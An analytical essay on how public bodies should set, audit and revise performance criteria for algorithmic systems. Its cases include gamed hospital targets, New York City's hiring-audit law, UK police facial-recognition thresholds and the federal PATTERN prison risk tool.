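Ambulance services had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that services classed as life-threatening also varied, from fewer than 10% to more than 50%. Some of that variation could be honest disagreement, but a service can also improve its figure by moving slow calls into another category.

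The worst harm was in work that nobody measured. The eye hospital in Bristol met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A consultant there told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost vision over two years as a result.

Later studies are more favourable to the targets. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compares England with Scotland, which had no such regime at the time, and finds that the targets reduced waiting for planned treatment, with no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) finds that, as expected, many patients left just before the four-hour limit. It estimates that the target cut the affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their mortality by 14%, although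 doctors also admitted more patients to hospital to meet it.

Bunching shows that people are responding to a threshold, but it doesn't show that the response is harmful. A recorded stay of 3 hours and 55 minutes could mean that the hospital treated the patient sooner or that it altered the record. To tell the two apart, someone has to look at an outcome the target doesn't measure, as Gruber, Hoe and Stoye did with deaths.

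### Good results can raise next year's target

An office that wants to keep its criteria up to date might raise the target whenever the supplier beats it. The supplier then has a reason not to beat it by much. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose the benefit office pays its supplier $10,000 for each point of precision above a target, and deducts the same amount for each point below. The first year's target is 40%. The supplier can reach 45% with no extra work, or 50% by spending $30,000 that year on better data. The table shows the supplier's profit from the bonus scheme over two years.

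| Supplier's choice | Precision, year 1 | Precision, year 2 | Profit if the target stays at 40% | Profit if year 1's result becomes year 2's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work in both years | 50% | 50% | $140,000 | $40,000 |
| Extra work in year 1 only | 50% | 45% | $120,000 | $20,000 |
| Extra work in year 2 only | 45% | 50% | $120,000 | $70,000 |
| No extra work | 45% | 45% | $100,000 | $50,000 |

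With a fixed target, the supplier does best by working hard in both years. If the target follows the supplier's results, the supplier does best by holding back in the first year. With 1,700 flags a year, holding back means 85 more investigations of people whose claims were in order. The office would see the supplier beat its target in both years and improve steadily.

Martin Weitzman (1980) worked out the general case in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. Suppose that when a supplier beats its target, the next year's target rises by a share *λ* of the excess, and that the supplier discounts future money at an annual rate *r*. In a contract with no fixed end, an extra point this year raises next year's target by *λ*, the following year's by *λ*(1 − *λ*), and so on. After subtracting the bonuses lost to these higher targets, a share *r*/(*r* + *λ*) of the original incentive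 remains. If the target moves halfway to the latest result each year and the discount rate is 10%, the remaining share is one-sixth, so a bonus of $10,000 a point motivates the supplier about as much as $1,700 a point would with a fixed target.

Weitzman was thinking partly of Soviet factories, whose managers knew that a good year would bring a harder plan. Hugh Macartney's *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (2016) examines North Carolina schools, where pupils' earlier scores helped set a school's later targets. A school that keeps its pupils for more years has more to lose from high early scores, and Macartney found the pattern of lower scores that a ratchet would produce. Bevan and Hood describe the ratchet as a risk in English health care, but most of their evidence concerns thresholds and neglected work.

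The ratchet can also work downwards. If the office lowers any criterion that the system misses, a supplier might let the system miss it. It is therefore risky to use the system's own score as the only evidence that its target is out of date. The office can avoid both problems by basing revisions on things the supplier cannot influence, such as group B's base rate or results at other offices with different suppliers.

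### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not itself stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.50. But applicants can read the posted ratios, and most employers and lawyers will compare them with 0.80.

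Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for these audits at 391 employers. The students found them at 18, or about 5%. *Applied and Filtered* reports that 96% of the posted audits had ratios above 0.80. Counting each of the 18 employers once cannot give 96%, since 17 out of 18 is 94%, so the figure may include several audits from the same employer.

The tools may be fair, at least on this measure. Suppliers of hiring tests have long known that clients want to meet the four-fifths rule, and some adjust their models before selling them. Employers who take fairness seriously may also be more likely to obey a new law on it.

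The posted ratios may also be high because employers publish good results and withhold bad ones. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.65 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. One that posts nothing may face no consequences, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide whether their tools do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and suggest that employers' discretion may explain the high ratios.

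How much selection the second reading needs depends on how many of all the tools in use would pass. If 96% of posted audits pass, there are 24 passes for every failure. If 80% of all the tools in use would pass, employers with passing results need to be only six times as likely to post them as employers with failing ones. If half would pass, they need to be 24 times as likely. Six times is easy to believe when posting a failing audit risks a lawsuit and not posting it risks very little. The posted audits are compatible with either pass rate, so they are almost useless as evidence about the tools that employers did not report on.

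Other research on the law gives some support to the second reading. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. They found that industry lobbying had helped narrow the definition of a covered tool. A narrower definition can be more useful to employers than a lower threshold, because they don't have to report any ratio for a tool outside the definition.

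In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. To learn what the missing audits would have found, the city would have to audit a random sample of employers that posted nothing, or require employers to file every completed audit with the department.

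Even if the first reading is right, a high ratio gives limited reassurance. Barcelona's employment agency had a ratio of 0.93 for hiring overall, but 0.758 for shortlisting women for full-time jobs. New York's rules also allow audits to pool data from several employers under certain conditions, so a tool could pass even if one employer's ratio was well below 0.80.

### The Police National Database

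British police lobbied to change a new threshold that caused them difficulty. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. Officers search it with existing images, such as stills from security cameras, and software returns possible matches that score above a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software, forces make around 25,000 searches a month, and a trained operator and then an investigating officer must examine any match before police act on it.

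The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. The policing minister told Parliament that the laboratory shared its first findings in March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias that October (Jones, 2026, *Police*). The final report followed in April 2025, and the government published it in December.

The software was good at finding people who were in the database. At the setting the police used, it returned the right person in over 99% of test searches. The trouble was with people who were not in the database. The laboratory's report gives these rates for one of the lower thresholds, where a false positive is a search that returns somebody even though the right person isn't there:

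| Person in the search image | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The average for Black people hides the fact that the false positive rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women at certain settings.

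Wilding and Boffey obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy among forces. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also reduced the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

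The forces argued that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". According to the documents, the higher threshold did reduce bias by race, age and sex, so the dispute was about whether that reduction justified the less useful results. A higher threshold could exclude correct matches, which may score low because photographs from crime scenes are often dark or blurred. If it excludes the only lead in a rape case, the victim and anyone the attacker assaults next may suffer.

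But the fall from 56% to 14% does not establish that cost, because it counts right and wrong matches together. Out of 25,000 searches, it means a fall from 14,000 with a possible match to 3,500. Either of these invented cases would produce it:

| | Right matches lost | Only wrong matches lost | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly false leads | 200 | 10,300 | 10,500 |
| Mostly true leads | 6,600 | 3,900 | 10,500 |

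The higher threshold would have saved officers a lot of wasted work in the first case, but lost them thousands of useful leads a month in the second. The police could have found out which case was closer to the truth by rerunning, at both thresholds, past searches in which investigators had since confirmed who the person was. The share of searches that return a possible match is a poor basis for the decision either way, because software that returned a random face every time would score 100%.

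Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also pointed out that wrong matches divert police resources. This second objection holds even if the only concern is what helps the police, since a longer list of suspects is an advantage only if checking it produces useful leads.

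The Home Office relies on the human checks, which surely stop most wrong matches from going further but don't remove the disparity. If operators reject 95% of wrong matches in every group, a rate of 9.9% falls to about 0.5% and a rate of 0.1% falls to 0.005%, which is still a hundredfold difference. The police inspectorate also found that officers don't always check as carefully as they should.

Wilding and Boffey note that by November 2025 forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that the inspectorate found police do not always log their use of facial recognition. This makes the lack of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring, because without a log someone can become a suspect with no record of why. An arrest count would also leave out people whom officers questioned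 and then released.

The police were also choosing between two settings of old software. Their version dates from 2020, and its maker, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that later upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). In US government tests, the false-match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 version of Cognitec's software to 0.5% with a 2024 version. Those tests used different images, so they don't show how an upgrade would have performed in Britain. But they suggest that the police had to choose between reducing bias and getting more leads partly because the software hadn't been upgraded.

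Meanwhile, the same inspectorate was urging forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against databases before closing any investigation, in a report described by Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. A force that follows this advice will treat more searches and possible matches as progress and will notice at once when a higher threshold reduces them, but nobody was counting wrong matches in the same way.

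The system was failing a sound criterion. Wrong matches had not become less harmful, nor had it become more acceptable for them to fall mainly on Black women. Lowering the threshold again let the forces carry on as if the standard had been wrong. They might still have had a case for a temporary exception, for example in murder investigations, but they would have needed evidence about the leads they had lost.

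The Home Office has bought a different algorithm from another company, Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that it can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups. The Home Office planned to test it in operation in early 2026 and put it into service that year. It intends to base the recommended settings partly on the laboratory's tests, but says the police can consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy". If the fair settings return fewer leads than officers are used to, the same complaint could lead to another reversal.

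The government also asked the inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected people. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate's report covers 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the threshold was raised, though the two figures may not cover the same databases. The inspectorate also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a new legal framework and an independent oversight body that can enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). The police case went wrong both in who had the power to revise the threshold and in how its effects were measured.

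### Measures that are harder to game

Random checks help because they are harder to prepare for. In 2003 the government judged emergency departments on their waiting times during one week in March, which hospitals knew about in advance. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations that week. If the government had picked a week at random afterwards, a hospital could only have gamed the measure by keeping up that effort all year, which would have given patients most of the benefit.

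A check deters gaming only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If a supplier can save $50,000 by cutting corners and the office has a 10% chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed $500,000. In New York, fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day counts separately, so a year of violations could cost an employer about $546,000. The law's weak point is therefore the low chance of getting caught. The city finds one case where state auditors find 17, and raising the fines would achieve little until that improves.

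Undisclosed test cases stop the supplier from tuning its system to the test. The benefit office could set aside 2,000 recent claims that investigators have fully checked, and never show the supplier the right answers. This does not work if the system can recognise the test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that detected laboratory conditions and turned on the full emissions controls only there. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A supplier that runs its software on its own servers could easily recognise the test if the office sent all 2,000 claims in one batch on a Sunday, so the office should mix them with ordinary claims over several weeks. It also needs to replace the test claims periodically, because each result it shares gives the supplier some information about them.

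Secret cases also cause problems for honest suppliers. A supplier that fails can't see which claims it got wrong, so it may struggle to fix the fault or to challenge a mistake in the office's answers. The office could release a few of the failed cases and retire them from the test, or let an independent expert examine the whole set.

Using several measures at once prevents the easiest ways of gaming a threshold. If the benefit office's contract also required a true-positive rate of at least 75%, the supplier could not pass by flagging only 500 obvious errors, because that would catch just 40% of all errors. For the Police National Database, useful measures might be the numbers of confirmed identifications, wrong matches that operators rejected, and people whom officers approached by mistake, each broken down by group. The police could not have improved all of these just by moving the threshold.

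However, adding measures raises the chance of a false alarm, as repeating tests does. An acceptable system with a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent measures will fail at least one 40% of the time. The office will then have to make exceptions, and suppliers will learn to ask for them. Combining the measures into one score avoids this problem but allows a supplier to offset serious harm to one group with a small improvement for a larger one.

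Some work can never be measured well. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) showed that if an employer values two tasks but can measure only one, strong rewards for that one draw effort away from the other, and weaker rewards can be better overall. This is an argument for attaching less money to precision, and it also suggests keeping some measures out of the contract. The benefit office's survey of missed rent payments is useful partly because nobody is paid according to its results. If the supplier's bonus depended on them, the supplier would have a reason to influence who answered and how the questions were worded.

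### Keeping the rules vague on purpose

An office could go further and refuse to reveal which measures count. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) analysed when this benefits the employer in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. In their model, the employer wants a worker to balance two tasks, but only the worker knows which one is easier for them. If the employer hides how much each task counts, the worker may do some of both to avoid a bad result, instead of concentrating on the easier one.

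Suppose the supplier has ten weeks to improve precision, and each week's work gains either 1.1 points in group A or 1 point in group B. If the office pays $10,000 per point gained in either group, the supplier earns most by spending all ten weeks on group A. Suppose instead that the office pays $20,000 per point for only one group, and flips a coin after the ten weeks to decide which.

| Supplier's choice | Known rule | Coin picks group A | Coin picks group B | Average with the coin |
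|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks on group A | $110,000 | $220,000 | $0 | $110,000 |
| Five weeks on each group | $105,000 | $110,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 |

Working only on group A still earns slightly more on average, but has a 50% chance of earning nothing. A risk-averse supplier will usually give up $5,000 to avoid that risk, so group B gets its five weeks of work.

The result depends on how much the supplier fears risk and on the difference between the tasks. A large company with hundreds of contracts might not care about one coin toss, and would put all its effort into group A as before. If a week's work gained 3 points in group A, splitting the time would cost the supplier a third of its average payment, and it might well gamble on group A alone. Ederer, Holden and Meyer also point out that a worker who bears more risk has to be paid for it or will work less hard. So vagueness is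 most useful when the employer badly wants balance and the worker's preference for one task is fairly weak.

Bevan and Hood had similarly proposed more randomness in the government's assessments of English hospitals, which would make the assessments somewhat less transparent. Transparency can matter a great deal in public services, because published criteria help keep bidding fair and officials honest. The people a system flags also have a claim to it, since they can't challenge a decision without knowing the standard behind it.

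The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for possible welfare fraud. It kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise game the system by changing their behaviour to avoid detection. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague found SyRI unlawful under the right to private life, according to *Applied and Filtered*. The lack of transparency was a large part of the court's reasoning, because neither the people affected nor the court could check how the model worked.

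Much of this conflict disappears if the office keeps only the draw secret. It can publish both measures, both thresholds and the 50% chance of each, and have someone independent flip a coin in public after the work is done. The supplier then knows every rule but can't predict which measure will decide its bonus. The office can likewise publish how it will select random checks and hidden test cases without revealing which ones it has selected. An official with no power over the draw also can't use it to favour anyone.

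Secrecy about the threshold itself is much harder to defend. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the Police National Database was using. Knowing it would hardly help a suspect avoid a match, so it is difficult to see what gaming the refusal prevents. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders cannot look up the corresponding error rates in the laboratory's report or tell whether the police have changed it again.

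## Rules for changing a criterion after deployment

A revision procedure should let a public body replace an outdated criterion without making it easy to drop a sound one. A body that never revises its criteria will eventually enforce one that protects nobody. But if it revises them whenever someone complains, it may do what British police chiefs did when they raised a biased search setting and then restored the old one a month later.

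### A procedure, and the reason for each step

The purpose of a criterion should stay fixed, while the measure and the number can change. The benefit office might record that it limits needless investigations because they take up claimants' time and worry them, and that neither group should face investigations on much weaker evidence than the other. Anyone who proposes lowering the precision floor from 40% to 35% then has to explain how 35% serves that purpose better under present conditions, not just that the supplier can't reach 40%. Officials may decide that recovering money matters more than sparing claimants, but that is a change of policy, and someone who answers to voters should make it openly.

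The office should announce its review dates and triggers before it sees any results. It could review the criteria every January and whenever a statistical alarm goes off, the supplier installs a new version, or the office changes what happens to people who are flagged. The January review is needed because some changes set off no alarm. Without an announced schedule, reviews tend to happen when someone dislikes the results. If the office reviews a limit only after the system misses it, and each review either keeps or loosens the limit, the limit can never become stricter.

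The decision to change a criterion should be made by someone who isn't judged by whether the system meets it. The supplier and the head of the fraud unit both look better under an easier criterion, so they shouldn't have a vote. They should still submit evidence and answer questions, because they know the most about the system. The office could give the decision to its internal auditors, another department or a panel. A claimants' organisation would be a useful member of a panel, but it shouldn't decide alone because it has an interest in fewer investigations.

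The office should calculate the old and new criteria on the same cases for a period. Otherwise nobody can tell a change in the system from a change in the measurement. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics redesigned the survey behind the unemployment rate, it ran the new questionnaire alongside the old one for 18 months before switching in January 1994, so that it could estimate how much of any jump in the rate came from the new questions.

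Finally, the office should publish its reasons, the figures under the old and new criteria, and the names of those who asked for the change. Outsiders can then challenge bad arguments and spot patterns across decisions, such as five revisions in a row that all made the supplier's job easier. The office can do this without revealing its hidden test cases.

### Revising the benefit office's precision floor

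After group B's base rate fell to 4%, the office's overall precision was 43.6%, above the 40% floor. That floor was outdated, given the purpose the office recorded. Suppose the January review replaces it with a requirement of 40% precision in each group and applies this to the same year's claims. Group A passes with 47%, but group B has 25%, so the system fails the new criterion.

The office now has to decide what to do about the system. Suppose a higher operating threshold would lower the true-positive rate from 80% to 60% and the false-positive rate from 10% to 3%. The office could apply the higher threshold to everyone or only to group B.

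| | Current threshold | Higher threshold for everyone | Higher threshold for group B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, group A | 47% | 69% | 47% |
| Precision, group B | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| Wrongly paid claims missed | 176 | 352 | 192 |
| Needless investigations | 912 | 274 | 778 |
| Gap in true-positive rates | 0 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| Gap in false-positive rates | 0 points | 0 points | 7 points |

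Raising the threshold for everyone meets the new criterion but doubles the number of missed errors. Of the 176 extra misses, 160 are in group A, where precision was already acceptable. The change prevents 638 needless investigations, so it reduces total harm only if the office considers a missed error less than about 3.6 times as bad as a needless investigation. This break-even ratio is 3.2 in group A and 8.4 in group B. If the office's ratio is between 3.2 and 8.4, the office would ideally raise the threshold only for group B.

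That would breach the contract's 5-point limits on both error-rate gaps, and the office would treat people with the same score differently because of their group. If the groups are racial, it may also be illegal.

A better system would make the choice easier. To reach 40% precision in group B while keeping a true-positive rate of 75%, it would need a false-positive rate below 4.7%. The office could put those figures in its next tender and, if it accepts more missed errors, use the higher threshold in the meantime. It should also set a minimum true-positive rate, so that the supplier can't meet the new precision floor by letting more errors through.

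The new criterion is also harder to measure. At the higher threshold the system flags only about 106 group B claims a year, so the standard error of the group's precision is nearly 5 points. Even if the true precision stayed at 45%, the measured precision would fall below 40% in about one year out of eight. The office should therefore investigate a single year below 40% before declaring a breach.

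### How ten acceptable updates can add up to a bad one

Suppose the contract lets the supplier install any update whose true-positive rate is at most one percentage point below the previous version's. A system that starts at 80% can fall to 70% after ten updates, even though every update passed. In an office with 1,000 wrongly paid claims a year, it would then miss 300 of them instead of 200.

Regulators sometimes approve a new drug because a trial shows that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the comparison for the next, a series of approvals can end with a drug that hardly works. Drug researchers call this biocreep. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon (2021) studied the same problem in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. They treated a stream of updates as a series of statistical tests. In their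 simulations, simple approval rules with no overall limit on errors regularly let performance decline.

They also designed two rules that limit how often bad updates are approved, while still approving most of the useful ones. One rule compares updates with a benchmark version, which a later version can replace only if it proves better. The guarantees depend on the population and the data source staying the same, which a public body usually can't assume.

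The simplest remedy for the benefit office is a fixed reference. The supplier must compare each update with the latest version and also show that it is within one point of the version that passed the original acceptance test. A second one-point loss would then fail, even if the first had passed. The office should keep a working copy of the reference version and run it on recent cases, because an old result of 80% may not be comparable if the claims have changed. It can move the reference upwards when a version is clearly better, but doing so after every small gain would create the ratchet effect.

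The burden of proof also matters a great deal. Suppose the office rejects an update only if a test shows a statistically significant loss. With 1,000 wrongly paid claims for each version and a one-sided test at the 5% level, an update that really loses two points would pass about 70% of the time, and more often in a smaller test. The office should instead require evidence that the loss is smaller than the permitted margin, so that an inconclusive test counts against the update.

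To have an 80% chance of showing that an equally good update loses less than one point, the office would need nearly 20,000 wrongly paid claims for each version if it tested them on separate claims. If it ran both versions on the same claims, and they disagreed on 4% of them, it would need about 2,500. A one-point margin is therefore too strict for this office to check in practice. With a two-point margin, running both versions on the same claims would take about 620, which the office could collect in a year.

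A criterion can drift through a series of small changes. An office that lowers its precision floor from 40% to 38%, then to 36%, can describe each change as minor. The published reasons for each change should therefore state how far the new threshold is from the original as well as from the previous one.

### Test cases wear out

Testing every update on the same saved cases makes comparisons more precise, but the results become less trustworthy as the supplier learns from them. Suppose the supplier submits 20 versions that all have a true-positive rate of 80%, and the office tests each on the same 1,000 wrongly paid claims. If the versions' errors were independent, the best result would average about 82.4% by chance, or about 85% on group B's original 200 wrongly paid claims. This overestimate would be smaller in practice because versions of one system usually miss many of the same claims,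 but it would grow if the supplier used each result to design the next version.

Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman, Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2015) showed in *The reusable holdout* how much using test data to build a model can inflate its test score. They generated 10,000 facts about each simulated case, none connected to the outcome, so no model could do better than 50%. An analyst then chose 500 of those facts, partly by checking which ones also seemed to predict the outcome in the test data. The model scored about 63% on the test data and 50% on new data.

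Their solution puts a program between the analyst and the test data, or holdout set. When the analyst asks how well a model performs, the program compares the model's results on the training data and the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a tolerance, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. It also adds noise to the tolerance, so the analyst can't find the exact boundary by asking repeatedly. The program can give only a fixed number of these noisy holdout results, after which the analyst needs new data. In the same simulation, this method correctly scored the useless model at about 50%.

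The noise has to be large enough to hide the influence of individual cases, so the method works best with thousands of cases. Group B has only 80 wrongly paid claims a year, so the noise could easily be larger than any difference the office cares about. A small office would do better to limit the supplier to a few tests a year and add newly investigated claims each time. It needs new claims anyway, because the old ones gradually become less representative of the people who apply.

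### The federal prison system's risk tool

The First Step Act of 2018 lets many federal prisoners earn credits towards an early move to supervised release, a halfway house or home confinement. How much they benefit depends partly on PATTERN, a tool that adds points for factors such as youth, criminal history and misconduct in prison, and subtracts them for completing programmes. One version predicts whether someone will be rearrested or return to federal prison within three years, and another predicts rearrest for violence. Each has separate scales for men and women. Cut-points divide the scores into minimum, low, medium and high risk, and a prisoner's overall level is the higher of the two.

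Eligible prisoners at minimum or low risk can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days in programmes. Those at medium or high risk earn 10 and have to petition the warden before they can use their credits.

In the First Step Act, Congress required the Attorney General to "review, validate, and release publicly" the assessment system every year, according to the Department of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*. The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hired one team to develop the tool in 2019 and a different team to review it in 2020. The second team soon found errors in the coding and scoring that the developers might have found themselves but had less reason to look for. The errors led to a rebuilt version, PATTERN 1.3.

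By January 2022 the department was considering new cut-points, according to *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (Johnson, 2022). Melissa Hamilton, who studies risk assessment, told Johnson that the tool might be worth saving because the alternative was the gut instinct of "very flawed humans".

That April, Attorney General Merrick Garland raised the cut-point between low and medium risk on the general tools and left the violence tools unchanged. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) gives three aims: more opportunities to earn credits, smaller racial disparities and continued public safety. It also compares the old and new cut-points on the same group of people, those released in fiscal years 2016 and 2017.

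| Men at minimum or low risk on the general tool | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cut-points | 55.7% | 31.7% | 51.0% | 21.7% | 70.0% |
| New cut-points | 65.2% | 43.1% | 64.4% | 33.8% | 78.9% |

Every group gained. Because the department published both rows, outsiders can check its conclusions. It states that the white share was 1.76 times the Black share under the old cut-points and 1.42 times under the new ones. The first ratio is right, but the second should be 1.51 (65.2 divided by 43.1). For Native American men, the department gives a ratio of 1.70, but its percentages give 1.93. The disparity shrank on this measure, but by less than the department reported.

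On another measure, the gap between Black and white men grew. Black men were 1.54 times as likely as white men to be in the medium or high group under the old cut-points, and 1.64 times as likely under the new ones. Whether the gap grew depends on the measure, which is a good reason to choose the measure before the revision.

The Department of Justice acknowledged that new cut-points would not directly correct the tool's differing accuracy across racial groups. A score that overstates someone's risk would still overstate it, although the new cut-points may put that person in a lower risk category.

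The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) applied PATTERN 1.3 to 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019. The review includes full counts, from which it is possible to calculate how many men at each level of the general tool were rearrested or returned to prison within three years:

| Risk level | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
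|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% | 20% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% | 53% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% | 80% |

Native American men at low risk were rearrested or returned to prison at a slightly higher rate than Black men at medium risk, yet only the Native American men qualify for the extra credit on this tool. Some of the differences arise because the groups' scores are spread differently within each level, so the reviewers also compared people with the same score. At the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to be rearrested or return to prison, Hispanic men 4.3 points less likely and Asian men 9.3 points less likely. Relative to white men's risk, the tool therefore overstated the risk of these three groups and understated that of Native American men by 12.5 points.

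The general tool for women overstated the risk for Black women by 7.9 points and for Hispanic women by 4.4. It overstated the risk for Asian women by an estimated 9.9 points, but there were only 96 of them and the result was not quite statistically significant. The violence tool understated the risk for Black men by 4.9 points, so lowering every Black prisoner's score would not solve the problem.

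For Black men, the general tool's overprediction had grown from 2 or 3 points among people released in 2016 and 2017. Over the same period the AUC hardly moved, from between 0.75 and 0.79 across the four tools for the 2016 releases to between 0.745 and 0.776 for the 2019 releases. An acceptance criterion based on the AUC would have missed the change. The reviewers think changes in arrest rates may explain some of it, but not all of the overprediction for Black women, which was already present in the data used to develop the tool.

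These results show that an annual review is not enough. The Act requires the department to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible", which sets no level at which anyone has to act. The reviewers could report that a disparity was worsening without triggering any further obligation. The results don't show that the 2022 revision failed, because everyone in the study left prison before the tool came into use in January 2020, and changing the cut-points can't alter a score.

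The department has also considered changing the measure. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) describes consultations in September 2022 at which outside experts and advocates urged the department to consider counting convictions instead of arrests. The ACLU's *PATTERN Public Comment* argues that nobody can settle whether the tool is fair until the department has dealt with the tool's errors, inputs and definition of recidivism. That goes a little too far, since the department can measure and reduce unequal accuracy under the present definition while it works on a better one. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on reconviction data, but the following year's review gave no date for when the data would be ready.

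If the data arrive, the department should calculate both measures again for the same people. Convictions are rarer than arrests, so switching to convictions would lower every group's recorded rate, and the disparities could shrink or grow even if behavior did not change.

The next review should be more informative than any so far because it was due to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, the first group to include prisoners whom staff had scored with PATTERN before release. The pandemic will make those results harder to interpret. As of January 2026, the last entry in *AG Reports on FSA*, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' public list of these documents, was still the August 2024 review of PATTERN. Earlier reviews had appeared in January 2021, December 2021 and March 2023, so the gaps were already growing. Two of the reviewers have also published their work in an academic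 journal, in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), but a journal article doesn't fulfil the government's duty to publish a review.

GAO, Congress's audit agency, was more positive. *Federal Prisons*, published in January 2026, concludes that the department validated the system as the Act requires, and lists version 1.3 as the latest. GAO also notes that a separate duty to report to Congress expired in 2025, and recommends that Congress consider renewing it.

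PATTERN's overseers did well on several steps of the procedure above. They had a review date, reviewers who had not built the tool, a comparison on the same people and published reasons. But they had no numerical trigger, and the final decision belonged to the head of the department that runs the prisons and has to reduce the disparities. The department called a 28.1% average recidivism rate among men in the lower group "consistent with public safety". That may be a reasonable judgement, but it would be more convincing if someone had set a maximum before seeing the figures.

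### Three legal models

US medical-device law comes closest to a complete system for planned changes. Since December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The FDA's guidance divides the plan into a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can install updates that follow it without submitting a new application. If an update fails the protocol's tests, the manufacturer should not install it.

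The law also prevents one source of biocreep by fixing the version of a device used for comparison. Many devices reach the US market because the FDA finds them equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has a change control plan, the FDA compares the new product with the version it originally authorised, not one the manufacturer has since updated.

Changing the plan's own test criteria generally requires another application to the FDA. This requirement makes it hard to loosen a sound criterion, but it also slows the replacement of an outdated one. The benefit office could use the same structure, with its own independent reviewer in place of the FDA.

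The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to changes in the system. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count. A provider can therefore avoid repeated assessments by describing future updates precisely, but it also has a reason to describe them as broadly as it can.

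A fall in group B's base rate would not be a substantial modification, because nothing in the system has changed, but other duties may cover it. Providers will have to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Public bodies will have to assess a system's likely effects on people's rights before first using it, and update the assessment when it is no longer accurate. An office that begins suspending payments would have to revise its description of the possible harm, although the Act doesn't explicitly require it to then revise its error limits.

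The Act's rules for the high-risk uses it lists have been postponed to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by that date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though the 2024 text requires those intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030. For a few years, an agency may therefore have a legal reason not to update an ageing system, even when it should.

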